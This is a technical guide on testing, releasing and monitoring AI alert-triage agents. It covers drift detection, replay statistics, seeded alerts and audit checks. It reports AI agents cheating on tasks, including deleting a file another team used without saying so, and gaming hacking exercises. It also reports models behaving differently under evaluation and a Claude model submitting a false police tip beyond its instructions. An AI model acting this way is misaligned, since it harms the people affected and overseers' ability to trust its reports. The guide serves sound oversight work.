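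Reference data is the hardest part to track because it changes often. Strictly speaking, each saved correction creates a new version, but a deployer can collect corrections and apply them once a day, so that each day has one manifest.

The manifest that Tetteh and colleagues use for their hazard-analysis tool lists the version of their own code, the model, the temperature, the random seed, the hashes of two input files and the exact command that started the run. These entries are enough to detect a change in anything the user controls, but not a change on the provider's servers. The firm should record the state of those servers as "unknown" in its own manifest so that nobody assumes they stayed the same.

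A hash of the manifest gives it an identifier that nobody can reuse for different contents. The software should first put the fields in a fixed order and format, as Jamshidi and colleagues do with their signed tool requests, so that an extra space doesn't look like a new version. It can then sign the hash, check the signature whenever the tool starts, and refuse to run if anything differs. The check doesn't stop someone who has stolen the signing key, a case Jamshidi and colleagues exclude. An old manifest also keeps its valid signature, so an attacker could reinstall a version with a known weakness unless the software checks a list of currently allowed versions.

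### Signed models and bills of materials

Deployers who run a model on their own computers can check its files for alterations. The publisher hashes the files and signs the list of hashes with a private key. The deployer recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with the matching public key.

The signature should cover more than the main file. Natanzi and Tang list malicious adapters (small add-on files that change a model's behaviour) and altered tokenizers (which split text into the pieces a model reads) among the ways to tamper with a model. A signature also can't reveal a flaw that existed before the publisher signed the model. For example, a model that learned from its training data to ignore one attacker's software would still have a valid signature.

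A software bill of materials lists the components of a program and where they came from. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets, and two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for them. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, a deployer can use the bill of materials to find which of its tools contain that component. The bill doesn't usually record prompts, permissions or thresholds, so it can't replace the manifest.

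Neither helps much with a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers. The deployer never receives the files and can identify the model only by its name.

### What a hosted model's name guarantees

Some model names include a date, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and refer to one fixed model. Others are undated, and the provider can point them at a newer model without changing the name. But an undated name can also refer to a fixed model, as it did for the model studied in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which had no dated name. Deployers therefore have to read the documentation to know which kind they have.

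*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two ways a name can mislead. In "product drift", the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. In "version drift", the model stays the same but the provider changes how it delivers it, for example with new serving software. The answers carry no notice of either change.

Undated model names carry the more obvious risk, because the provider can switch the model behind them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites two tests of ChatGPT-5, run two months apart under one such name, in which the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed.

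Fixed model names are safer, but *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* reports that a model's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed. The model in that study began refusing two questions it had previously answered. One part of its measured bias halved while a closely related part did not change, so an overall score could have hidden the shift. No setting fully restored the earlier behaviour.

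*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect that a dated GPT-4o snapshot showed in all eight runs in May 2026 and in none of the eight in June. Eight runs a month are enough to show a difference that large, but they don't identify its cause. The paper calls a silent model update "the only plausible explanation", which is too confident, because a change to the serving software could look the same from outside.

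### Detecting a change from the answers

Outsiders can now detect many of these changes cheaply. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent hosted models the letter "x" every hour and asked for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply. Their method uses the probabilities that some services return for the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between requests, so the method compares averages over 24 requests. In laboratory tests it could detect a single step of extra training, and checking a model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year.

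Over four months the group monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular provider, and found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included the GPT-4o snapshot that appeared to change the following year. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, so choosing an open model ensures stability only if the deployer also runs it. When the group asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers didn't answer and two wouldn't give details, though one of the latter, Nebius AI, said it made changes regularly.

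*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model from its answers alone, without the probabilities it assigns to words. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned those probabilities. At temperature 0, a model nearly always begins its answer to a given input with the same word. For a few inputs, two words are almost exactly tied, and the model may begin with either. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so that it begins with the same word every time.

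The method finds five such inputs and submits each one three times at every check. When two words are equally likely, three answers agree by chance a quarter of the time. The method uses several inputs because all five would do so only about once in a thousand checks. In 23 days of daily checks, 8 of 53 endpoints showed a lasting change. The researchers could confirm one of the eight from a public changelog, which showed that on 29 January 2026 Together AI had redirected the name of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

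Both tests can detect that something changed, but not what changed or whether it affects security work, so after a positive result it is sensible to retest the tool on known attacks. A deceptive provider could also recognise the test inputs and answer them with the old model. Tests that try to identify which model is answering have a similar weakness. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites one that told 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy using eight questions, and another study that found such tests unreliable when the substitution was subtle.

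Many deployers can't run any of these tests because they buy a finished triage agent and can't query its model directly. They can still submit the same few dozen invented alerts every morning and compare the verdicts, which would reveal a large change but probably not a small one. They can also require advance notice of changes and a version identifier with every verdict in the contract.

### How far behaviour moves

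A provider may not know that its model has changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults in the systems that served its Claude models. The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software sent about 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company balanced traffic made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up requests usually went to the same one.

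The second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally made the model put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious errors in code. The third arose when a new version of the code that chooses each word exposed a bug in a compiler, a program that translates code for the chips. The bug sometimes made the model overlook the most likely next word. It appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

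If the example firm's agent had used Sonnet 4, about 20 of its 125 alerts in that worst hour would have gone to the wrong servers, and the manifest would have been the same for all 125. Anthropic had run benchmarks and released its changes to small groups first, but neither revealed the problem. The benchmarks were too noisy, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong. Users' complaints prompted the investigation, and Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

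Deliberately switching models can have a much larger effect, even when the new model comes from the same company. The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

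| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports the last of these figures. The highest rate among these three Google models is nearly eight times the lowest, so a deployer can't assume that a model will behave like the one it replaces, even if both are from the same family. None of the 25 scenarios measures how well a model triages alerts, so the rates don't predict missed attacks. But a triage agent inclined to cheat could clear a long queue by dismissing alerts it hadn't investigated.

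Instructions also change how much models cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of hacking exercises under three prompts. The models cheated 33.0% of the time with no instruction about cheating and 8.5% of the time with the strictest warning, but that warning made four of them cheat more. A new prompt therefore needs testing just as a new model does, and the test needs to use the model that will run the prompt.

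### Replaying past attacks

A release normally begins with replay, in which the deployer runs the new version on past cases with known answers. The cases need to include plenty of harmless alerts, or a version that escalated everything would get a perfect score. At the example firm, a rise in needless escalations from 10% to 12% would add about five analyst-hours of work a day.

Suppose the firm replays 500 known attacks through both the old version of its agent and a proposed new one.

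| | New version catches | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 440 | 40 | 480 |
| Old version misses | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 450 | 50 | 500 |

The old version catches 96% of the attacks and the new one 90%. The 450 attacks on which they agree don't help to choose between them, so McNemar's test uses only the other 50. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the 50 would split roughly 25 to 25. The test measures how far the actual split is from even:

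(40 − 10)² / (40 + 10) = 900 / 50 = 18

Equally good versions would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time and would reach 18 about once in 45,000 comparisons, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The decline is probably between 3.3 and 8.7 percentage points. A 6-point decline would raise the firm's missed attacks from about four a week to between ten and eleven.

A low value does less to rule out a decline than a high value does to show one. If the old version alone had caught eight attacks and the new one alone had caught two, the statistic would be 3.6, just below the usual threshold. Yet a real decline of that size would let through about one more attack each week.

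Some disagreements are random. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites rates of 2.8% and 7.0% at which a 2023 model version gave a different answer when researchers repeated a question. On 500 attacks, that would produce 14 to 35 disagreements even if the model hadn't changed. Random disagreements should split about evenly, so they can't explain a 40 to 10 split. The firm should still run the old version twice to measure its own agent's rate.

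The test also assumes that the cases are independent. A single intrusion can set off many alerts, as one did at NCSA, and if all 40 of the firm's lost cases came from the same intrusion, the new version would have failed once, not 40 times. Someone has to read the lost cases to find out. If most of them involve the same technique, engineers may be able to repair the new version quickly. They can't safely check only the cases they think are at risk instead of running the replay, because *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no general way to predict which cases an update will make worse.

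### When replay misleads

Replay works well for a classifier, which receives a file and returns a label, but it is much less reliable for an agent that decides what to look up. The log contains only the results of the old version's queries. If the new version queries the laptop's email history and the old one never did, that result will be missing from the log.

Returning an error would penalise the new version for being thorough. Running the query today could give it an unfair advantage, because a web address that had no reports of abuse in November may be on every blocklist by January. The best solution is to save a complete copy of the relevant systems' data at the time of each attack, so that any version can query it, but that takes far more storage than the audit log. Deployers who don't have enough storage should at least count how many queries went unanswered and distrust the result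 if there were many.

Replay also favours the old version. The firm knows about many of its 500 attacks because the old version escalated them. The set leaves out attacks that the old version missed and nobody has since discovered, though the new version might have caught some of them.

### Shadow running, staged release and rollback

In shadow running, the new version investigates live alerts alongside the old one, but only the old version's decisions take effect. The new version can make its own queries while the data is fresh, but it should have read-only access.

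Shadow running takes time because attacks are rare. With 15 real attacks a day and the same rates as in the replay, the old version would catch about 1.2 a day that the new one missed, and the new one would catch about 0.3 that the old one missed. McNemar's statistic would average 3.8 after a week, just under the threshold, and 7.6 after two weeks. Analysts would have to determine correctly which version was right each time they disagreed, including on harmless alerts. If the new version escalated 75 harmless alerts a day that the old one dismissed, checking them would take about six extra hours a day.

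A version that passes can then take over the work gradually. The firm might give it 5% of alerts for a few days, then 25%, then all of them. The firm should divide the alerts by laptop or user, so that one version handles every alert about an intruder's activity on a given machine.

The early stages are useful for finding obvious faults. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra data that other versions didn't add, and Sonnet 4 wrote one program in JavaScript instead of Python. If a new model changed the format of its verdicts like that, the firm's other software might reject them all, and staff would notice within the hour. But a drop in the detection rate is much harder to notice. At 5%, the new version would see about five real attacks a week and miss one more every three weeks than the old version would. This limits the damage but gives the firm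 almost no chance of noticing the decline, so a small staged release can't replace replay or shadow running.

Rollback means returning to the old version if the new one does worse. It is much quicker if managers have agreed beforehand what would trigger it, such as a doubling of escalations, and if the complete old version is still ready to run. Restoring only the old prompt while keeping the new model would create a third, untested version. Natanzi and Tang list the lack of rollback among the weaknesses of deployed systems.

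Rollback doesn't correct decisions the new version has already made. After five days at 5%, that version would have dismissed roughly 675 alerts. Every record in the audit log carries a manifest identifier, so the firm can find exactly those alerts and rerun them through the old version.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The largest failed release of a security tool so far was an update to CrowdStrike's Falcon software on 19 July 2024. Falcon uses machine learning, but the fault was in an ordinary data file, not in its AI. At 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent Windows computers a content update, a small file that tells Falcon what suspicious behaviour to look for. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can stop the whole machine. Computers that received the file crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted.

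CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, explains the error. The file used a template with 21 fields, but the Falcon software supplied only 20 values to compare them with. Earlier files had a wildcard in the last field, which accepts any value, so Falcon never read the missing one. The July file was the first to require a specific value there. When Falcon tried to read a 21st value, it read memory past the end of the list and crashed.

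CrowdStrike's spring test of the template had also used a wildcard in the last field. The company's automatic validator was written as if Falcon supplied all 21 values, and it approved the July file. Earlier files of this kind had worked, and the company didn't try the new one on a real Windows machine before sending it to every eligible computer that was online. Some customers had chosen to stay one or two releases behind on the Falcon software, but that setting didn't apply to content files, so their machines crashed too.

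CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but a machine that crashes at startup often can't download a correction. Technicians had to start many of the affected machines in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they first needed a recovery key. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all those running Windows. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Parametrix, an insurer, estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion.

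Afterwards CrowdStrike made Falcon check the length of the list before reading from it, corrected the validator and widened its tests. It also began releasing content files in stages and gave customers control over when they receive them. Staging would probably have reduced the damage most. If the first stage had covered 1% of the computers that crashed, 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million, and even a first stage of a few hundred would have revealed the fault.

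### Urgent updates

Speed was a legitimate reason for sending content files straight to everyone, because attackers change their methods quickly and a day's delay in a new detection leaves customers exposed. But a crash shows up within minutes, and holding an update at 1% of machines for 15 minutes gives up very little protection, so every update should be held at least that long, however urgent it is.

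A decline in detection takes weeks to find, which is too long to delay an urgent release. Suppose the firm's new version, which misses an extra 0.9 attacks a day, also catches a new kind of attack that the old version always misses. If there is more than about one such attack a day, the new version misses fewer attacks overall for as long as they continue. Even then, the firm would usually do better to keep the old version and add one detection rule for the new attack, since engineers can test that rule in an afternoon. If it has to release the whole version early, it should record who allowed the exception and when it ends, then finish the skipped tests while the new version runs.

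### Pinning and retirement

Pinning a model, which means staying on one fixed snapshot, lets a deployer decide when to change versions. But the deployer misses any improvements in newer models, including any in resistance to prompt injection, and attackers have more time to practise against the old one.

A deployer using a hosted model can't stay pinned to one version forever. As *Auditing a Moving Target* argues, competition over capability and cost gives providers constant reasons to retire models. If a retired model's name stops working, the firm's 3,000 alerts a day go back to its analysts. A redirect like Together AI's is arguably worse, because the tool keeps running with a model that the firm never tested. The firm also can't roll back to a model that has been retired.

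The best compromise is to pin the model, add its retirement date to the manifest and replay known attacks through each successor as it appears. A firm that skips several generations has to deal with all their differences at once, probably close to the deadline. A firm could remove the deadline by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but it would then have to maintain the serving software itself. Anthropic's 2025 faults show how hard that can be even for the company that built the model.

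## Monitoring for missed attacks and drift

A pinned version of a tool can still perform worse over time, because attackers change their methods and the deployer changes its network. Someone therefore has to keep measuring the tool's performance on live work.

### Service health, detection quality and the agent's actions

A deployer needs to measure separately whether the service is running, how many real attacks it catches and what the agent does, because good results on one reveal little about the other two.

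Service health is the easiest to measure. Ordinary software can track how many alerts are waiting for a verdict, how long each one takes and how many searches fail, and it can report a fault within minutes. But these measures don't show whether the verdicts are correct. They would all look excellent even if the example firm's agent dismissed all 3,000 alerts a day without investigating any.

Detection quality is mainly the share of real attacks that the agent escalates. Measuring it can take weeks or months, mostly for statistical reasons.

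The agent's own actions need a third set of checks, because some mistakes would not change its speed or detection rate. For example, an agent could classify alerts well and still search a director's mailbox for no good reason, or upload a confidential document to a public scanning site.

### Why a missed attack produces no signal

An analyst usually discovers within minutes that the agent has escalated a harmless alert. But when the agent dismisses a real attack, the alert closes and nobody looks at it again. The firm finds out only if the intruder later does something noticeable, such as setting off another alert or demanding a ransom. If the intruder copies some files and leaves, the firm may never find out. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) cites an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. By then, the firm may be several versions past the one that made the mistake.

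This makes the firm's case records misleading. Its reviewers confirm about 13 attacks a day, all of which the agent escalated, so the records suggest a detection rate of 100%. If the agent's true rate fell from 96% to 80%, the reviewers would confirm about 11 attacks a day, and managers would probably think it had been a quiet week.

A tool's verdict categories can also hide missed attacks. CORTEX, the research triage agent that Wei and colleagues built, divides alerts into actionable and non-actionable. The non-actionable group includes "Undetermined" alerts, which have insufficient evidence. A deployer that counted only the two main groups would treat these alerts as harmless. It should count them separately and send them to a person.

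### How many dismissals to check

One way to find missed attacks is to reopen a random sample of dismissed alerts. At the example firm, the probability p that a dismissal is a missed attack is about 1 in 4,480.

If an analyst checks n dismissals, the chance that none of them is a missed attack is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to equal 5%. Taking logarithms gives np = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, which is very nearly 3, so

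n ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the firm, n is 3 × 4,480, or about 13,400 alerts. At 100 a day, that takes 134 days and about 1,100 analyst-hours.

Even this assumes the analyst recognises a missed attack on sight. In Microsoft's trial, analysts caught only 54% of the attacks the agent had wrongly cleared. At that rate, the firm would need about 250 days.

The rule also works in reverse. If an analyst checks n dismissals and finds no attacks, the true rate of missed attacks is probably below 3/n. An analyst who checks 100 dismissals a day for a month and finds no attacks in the 3,000 can conclude only that the rate is probably below about one in 1,000. At that rate, the tool could still miss 2.7 attacks a day, which would mean a detection rate of 82%.

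Clean months are also common, occurring about half the time if detection is at 96% and about one month in five if it is at 90%. Random checks therefore can't show a decline in time for the firm to do much about it. They are still worth some effort because they can reveal kinds of attack that nobody at the firm has thought of.

### Seeded alerts

A seeded alert is a harmless simulated attack placed in the live queue to see whether the tool catches it. For example, staff might run an intruder's password-stealing commands on a spare laptop that holds no real passwords. The firm knows the right verdict in advance, so it can check the tool's verdict on every seeded alert.

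Suppose the firm plants 100 seeds a week and raises an alarm if the agent misses eight or more. An agent that catches 96% of them misses an average of four a week. By the binomial distribution, it will miss at least eight in about 5% of weeks, so the firm can expect two or three false alarms a year. If detection falls to 90%, the chance of an alarm is about 79% in the first week and 96% within two weeks.

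A different threshold would exchange false alarms for missed declines.

| Alarm when the agent misses | False alarm, detection still 96% | Alarm if detection falls to 94% | Alarm if detection falls to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 11% | 39% | 88% |
| 8 or more | 5% | 25% | 79% |
| 10 or more | 0.7% | 8% | 55% |

None of these thresholds reliably catches the smaller decline, which would let through about two more real attacks a week. The firm could pool a month of results, since 400 seeds can reveal a smaller change than 100.

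Analysts would need eight hours to review the 96 seeds that the agent escalates each week. Software can remove most of them from the queue as soon as the agent has given its verdict, and leave a few to test the reviewers.

The bigger problem is that seeds may not resemble real attacks. Staff tend to simulate techniques they know and can run safely, so the agent might catch 96% of the seeds but a much smaller share of real attacks. If every seed comes from the same spare laptop, an agent that learns from analysts' corrections may learn that alerts from that laptop are always attacks. Its score on the seeds would then rise without it getting any better at detecting real attacks.

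An artificial test can also make an agent look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks at OpenAI. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, with the correct purpose and an incorrect one moving its success rate in opposite directions. These tasks were not alert triage, so the results can't be used to correct a seed score, but they suggest that the score could be wrong in either direction.

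A firm can reduce the bias by moving seeds between ordinary machines and basing new ones on recent real incidents. It should also report results by technique, because if only three of 100 seeds use a technique, the agent could miss all three every week without reaching the alarm threshold.

### What 1,247 investigations revealed

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) examined how triage agents come to dismiss real attacks. They replayed four days of recorded activity, including a multi-stage attack, through a live log system, which produced 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to the attack. Each agent started with one alert and had to decide what to search for, then escalate or dismiss the alert.

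The group first tested five common ways of organising an agent, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Each missed at least 40% of the attack alerts, and all five missed the same 26. The simplest approach did best. The table below compares three of the five with an agent the group designed afterwards.

| Approach | Attack alerts missed, of 225 | Tokens used per alert |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, with up to three searches | 91 | 5,075 |
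| Three separate investigations and a majority vote | 122 | 28,002 |
| One investigation, followed by questions to check the verdict | 158 | 33,438 |
| Redesigned agent (AIDA) | 7 | 33,942 |

In one approach, an agent reviewed its own verdicts and corrected 16 errors, but changed 79 correct verdicts to wrong ones. A deployer therefore can't rely on an agent's review of its own verdicts as monitoring.

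The agents often treated an empty search result as a sign of safety, though it may mean only that they searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine. ReAct, which chooses each search in light of the previous result, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. For harmless alerts, the dismissal rate was almost the same in both cases for all five approaches.

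This is a correlation, and attacks that leave few records may be harder to recognise. But one comparison suggests that the searches themselves matter. On the 120 attack alerts where both ReAct and the single-pass approach found records, ReAct escalated 79 and the single-pass approach escalated 85. ReAct did worse overall largely because its searches more often found no records.

### The redesigned agent

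AIDA divides the work among four components. The Strategist chooses the searches and proposes a verdict, while ordinary software runs the searches and records empty results differently from failed searches. The Adversary then challenges the verdict without seeing the Strategist's reasoning. The Judge makes the final decision and needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. If important evidence is missing, the Judge can order another round.

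AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and caught 23 of the 26 that all five earlier approaches had missed. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the others. It cost about 11 cents per alert, compared with less than two cents for the single-pass approach. At the example firm, that would be $327 a day instead of $48.

The 3.1% figure is a poor guide to how AIDA would do in a real SOC. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules about failed web requests. Neither rule produced a harmless alert in the sample, but in a real SOC, broken links and badly written programs also cause failed web requests. On this sample, a script that escalated every alert from those two rules and no others would have missed five attacks and raised no false alarms, which beats AIDA on both counts.

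A second test, on a different recorded attack with more varied techniques, is better evidence. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts, but with so few alerts, its true miss rate could be as high as a quarter.

The debate between components may also matter less than it seems. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught 93% of attacks, the same share as the full system, with less than a fifth of the tokens. The full system raised fewer false alarms, but the overall difference could have been due to chance. A deployer could probably get much of the benefit by instructing a single agent to treat a search that finds nothing as inconclusive.

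### Early warning from search records

Because empty searches are linked to missed attacks, the firm can track the daily share of dismissals in which no search returned a record. Its audit log already contains every search and result, so software can calculate this share immediately, without anyone having to know which alerts were attacks.

If engineers rename the field that holds laptop names in the network log, the agent's searches still run without errors but no longer match anything. Service health looks normal, but the share of dismissals without records might jump from 19% to 40% that day. The seeds could take a week or two to reveal the problem, and random checks could take months.

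With 2,687 dismissals a day, chance alone would move a 19% share by about 1.5 percentage points in either direction. Work also varies between weekdays and weekends, so the firm should compare Mondays with earlier Mondays. A rise of five points would justify an investigation.

A second warning sign is that the agent gathers less evidence before dismissing alerts than before escalating them, as measured by searches that return records. Four of the five earlier approaches did this, while AIDA averaged 2.8 such searches before a dismissal and 1.9 before an escalation. If the firm's agent began to show this pattern after months of thorough searching, an engineer should find out why.

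### Checking the riskiest dismissals

Search records can also help analysts choose which dismissals to reopen. Across the five earlier approaches, investigations that found no records accounted for 35% of the missed attacks but about a fifth of the correctly dismissed alerts. If the firm's agent followed the same pattern and analysts checked only dismissals where the agent had found no records, they would still need about 75 days for a 95% chance of finding a missed attack, down from 134.

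Adding other signs of risk, such as a low confidence score or an alert about an administrator's account, should help. Suppose the combined signs picked out 5% of dismissals, and these contained 40% of the missed attacks. One in 560 of these dismissals would then be a missed attack, and analysts checking 100 a day would need only 17 days. A firm can't know beforehand whether its signs are that good.

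The firm should check some low-risk dismissals at random, because an attack that looks ordinary in every respect will appear only there. It might spend 75 of its daily checks on the 134 risky dismissals and 25 on the other 2,553. To estimate the total number of missed attacks, it must then weight each one it finds. A missed attack in the risky group counts as about 1.8 (134/75), while one in the other group counts as about 102 (2,553/25). Without the weights, the firm would overestimate its overall miss rate because it checks risky alerts more often.

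### Measuring drift

Drift in the inputs is easier to measure than drift in detection, because it doesn't require true outcomes. A common measure is the population stability index, which came from credit scoring. It sorts values into groups and compares each group's share now, aᵢ, with its share in an earlier period, bᵢ:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ/bᵢ)

The index is zero if nothing has changed. By convention, a value below 0.1 is a small change and a value above 0.25 is a large one. The example below uses invented figures for the agent's confidence that the alerts it dismissed were harmless.

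| Confidence | Earlier share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–80% | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |
| 80–90% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 90–100% | 50% | 30% | 0.102 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.241 |

A value of 0.24 is just short of a large change. The agent is dismissing many more alerts with confidence barely high enough to dismiss them, and an engineer should look at what those alerts have in common.

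A change in the index may have a harmless cause. If the firm moves 500 employees to new laptops, many inputs will change, and the agent may handle all of them correctly. It is more dangerous when attacks change and the index barely moves. Only 0.5% of the firm's alerts are real attacks, so even if every attacker switched methods overnight, the index might move by as little as 0.0005.

The index also can't detect a change in what the same input means. Suppose only intruders used a certain remote-control program last year, and this year the firm's own help desk adopts it. The alert looks the same, but the right verdict is now usually "harmless". If intruders instead took up a program that staff had always used, the tool would miss attacks. A deployer therefore needs seeds and checks of real dismissals as well as the index.

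### Testing classifiers in date order

The longest experience with drift comes from malware classifiers. Researchers used to mix samples from several years, train a classifier on a random part and test it on the rest. A classifier could then be trained on a program written in September and tested on a close relative from July, but a deployed classifier can't learn from programs that don't exist yet. TESSERACT, a 2019 study of Android malware by Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, drew wide attention to the problem. It showed that classifiers with excellent published results did much worse when trained on older samples and tested on newer ones.

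For AI that filters alerts, Ndichu and colleagues recommend training on roughly the earliest 70% of the data, testing on the rest, and reporting how performance declines over time. Monthly results matter more than their average, which doesn't show the decline. For example, a classifier trained on files up to June might catch 95% of malware in July, 92% in August, 86% in September and 78% in October, for an average of 88%. A firm that wants at least 90% each month would have to retrain it about every two months.

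The labels need the same care as the files, because security companies sometimes recognise a malicious file only weeks after it first appears. If researchers train the classifier with labels that didn't exist at the time, they give it an advantage it won't have in use.

Tests of language-model agents can have the same fault. The model's training data probably includes published reports of well-known attacks, so it may recognise an old attack from a description instead of working out what happened. The firm should report separately how its agent does on attacks that took place after the model's training cutoff. It can do this with the same collection of known attacks that it replays before each release.

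### Alarms, owners and advisory mode

Measurements are useful only if somebody acts on them, so each one needs an alarm threshold, a named owner and a response that starts automatically if the owner is unavailable. The firm might use the following set, invented here as an example.

| Measurement | Alarm | Owner | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | An alert waits 15 minutes for a verdict | On-call engineer | Waiting alerts go to analysts |
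| Dismissals without records | Five points above normal for that weekday | Log engineer | Agent can't dismiss alerts that depend on the affected log |
| Seeds | Eight of 100 missed | Detection lead | Another 100 seeds within two days |
| Repeat seeds | Eight of 100 missed again | SOC manager | Advisory mode for the most sensitive alerts |
| Agent's actions | One attempt to exceed its permissions | SOC manager | Agent keeps only its permission to read |

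In advisory mode (level L1 in Zeltser's matrix), the agent recommends a verdict and a person decides. A containment agent can switch to this mode fairly easily because it takes few actions, and each one then waits for a person. A triage agent dismisses far too many alerts for people to confirm every dismissal, so it can realistically switch only for the alerts where a missed attack would do the most harm, such as those about payment servers and administrators' accounts.

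The second batch of seeds prevents needless fallbacks. An agent that still catches 96% would fail two batches in a row only about once in 440 tests. If detection had fallen to 90%, the agent would fail both about 63% of the time, and would be tested again the following week. The second batch can delay the fallback by up to two days, which would be too long for a sudden failure, so the fallback should start at once if the agent misses 30 of the first 100 seeds.

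The switch to advisory mode should be automatic, but only the owner should be able to restore normal operation, after someone has found the cause. Otherwise an intermittent fault could repeatedly switch the agent's authority on and off. An attacker might also trigger alarms to swamp the analysts, so the firm should rehearse the fallback.

The monitoring can also fail. If the program that plants the seeds stops working, the agent will have no seeds to miss, and the chart will show no misses for the week. The firm should therefore raise an alarm whenever it has fewer than 100 verdicts on seeds, whatever those verdicts are.

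### An action nobody noticed for 72 days

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The model, which was not a security tool, was making up example tasks on random web pages and carrying them out as part of an automated test. One page had a police form for witnesses, and the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

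Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website "when it should not have". Anthropic had told the model never to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form ...", according to the report as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

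The tip was in Anthropic's own test logs, but the company did not find it until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police system had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, and that they called the delay "unacceptable".

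Anthropic says that the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact, and in this one the spam filter helped limit the impact. A security agent could do far more damage in 72 days. For example, if it wrongly added an intruder's address to a list of trusted addresses, the intruder could use the firm's network for ten weeks, even though the log recorded the mistake in full.

Random checks would probably have missed the tip. Someone reading one in every 100 test runs would have had a 1% chance of picking the run that contained it. Sampling can estimate how often a common error happens, but finding a single harmful action requires software that checks every record. A rule that flagged every form submitted to an outside site would have caught the tip the same night. In a test with thousands of web pages, however, such a rule might also flag hundreds of harmless forms that someone would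 have to read.

The example firm's agent writes 60,000 records a day, so software has to compare every action with the agent's permissions and flag exceptions for review. If it flags 20 a day and each takes three minutes to read, the review takes an hour. The owner should sign off each day's review, even when there are no exceptions, so that a manager can tell that someone checked.

Some permissions may be impossible to monitor well enough. After the false tip, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". A deployer can likewise withhold a permission until it has a working check on how the agent uses it.

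## Red-team exercises against the tool

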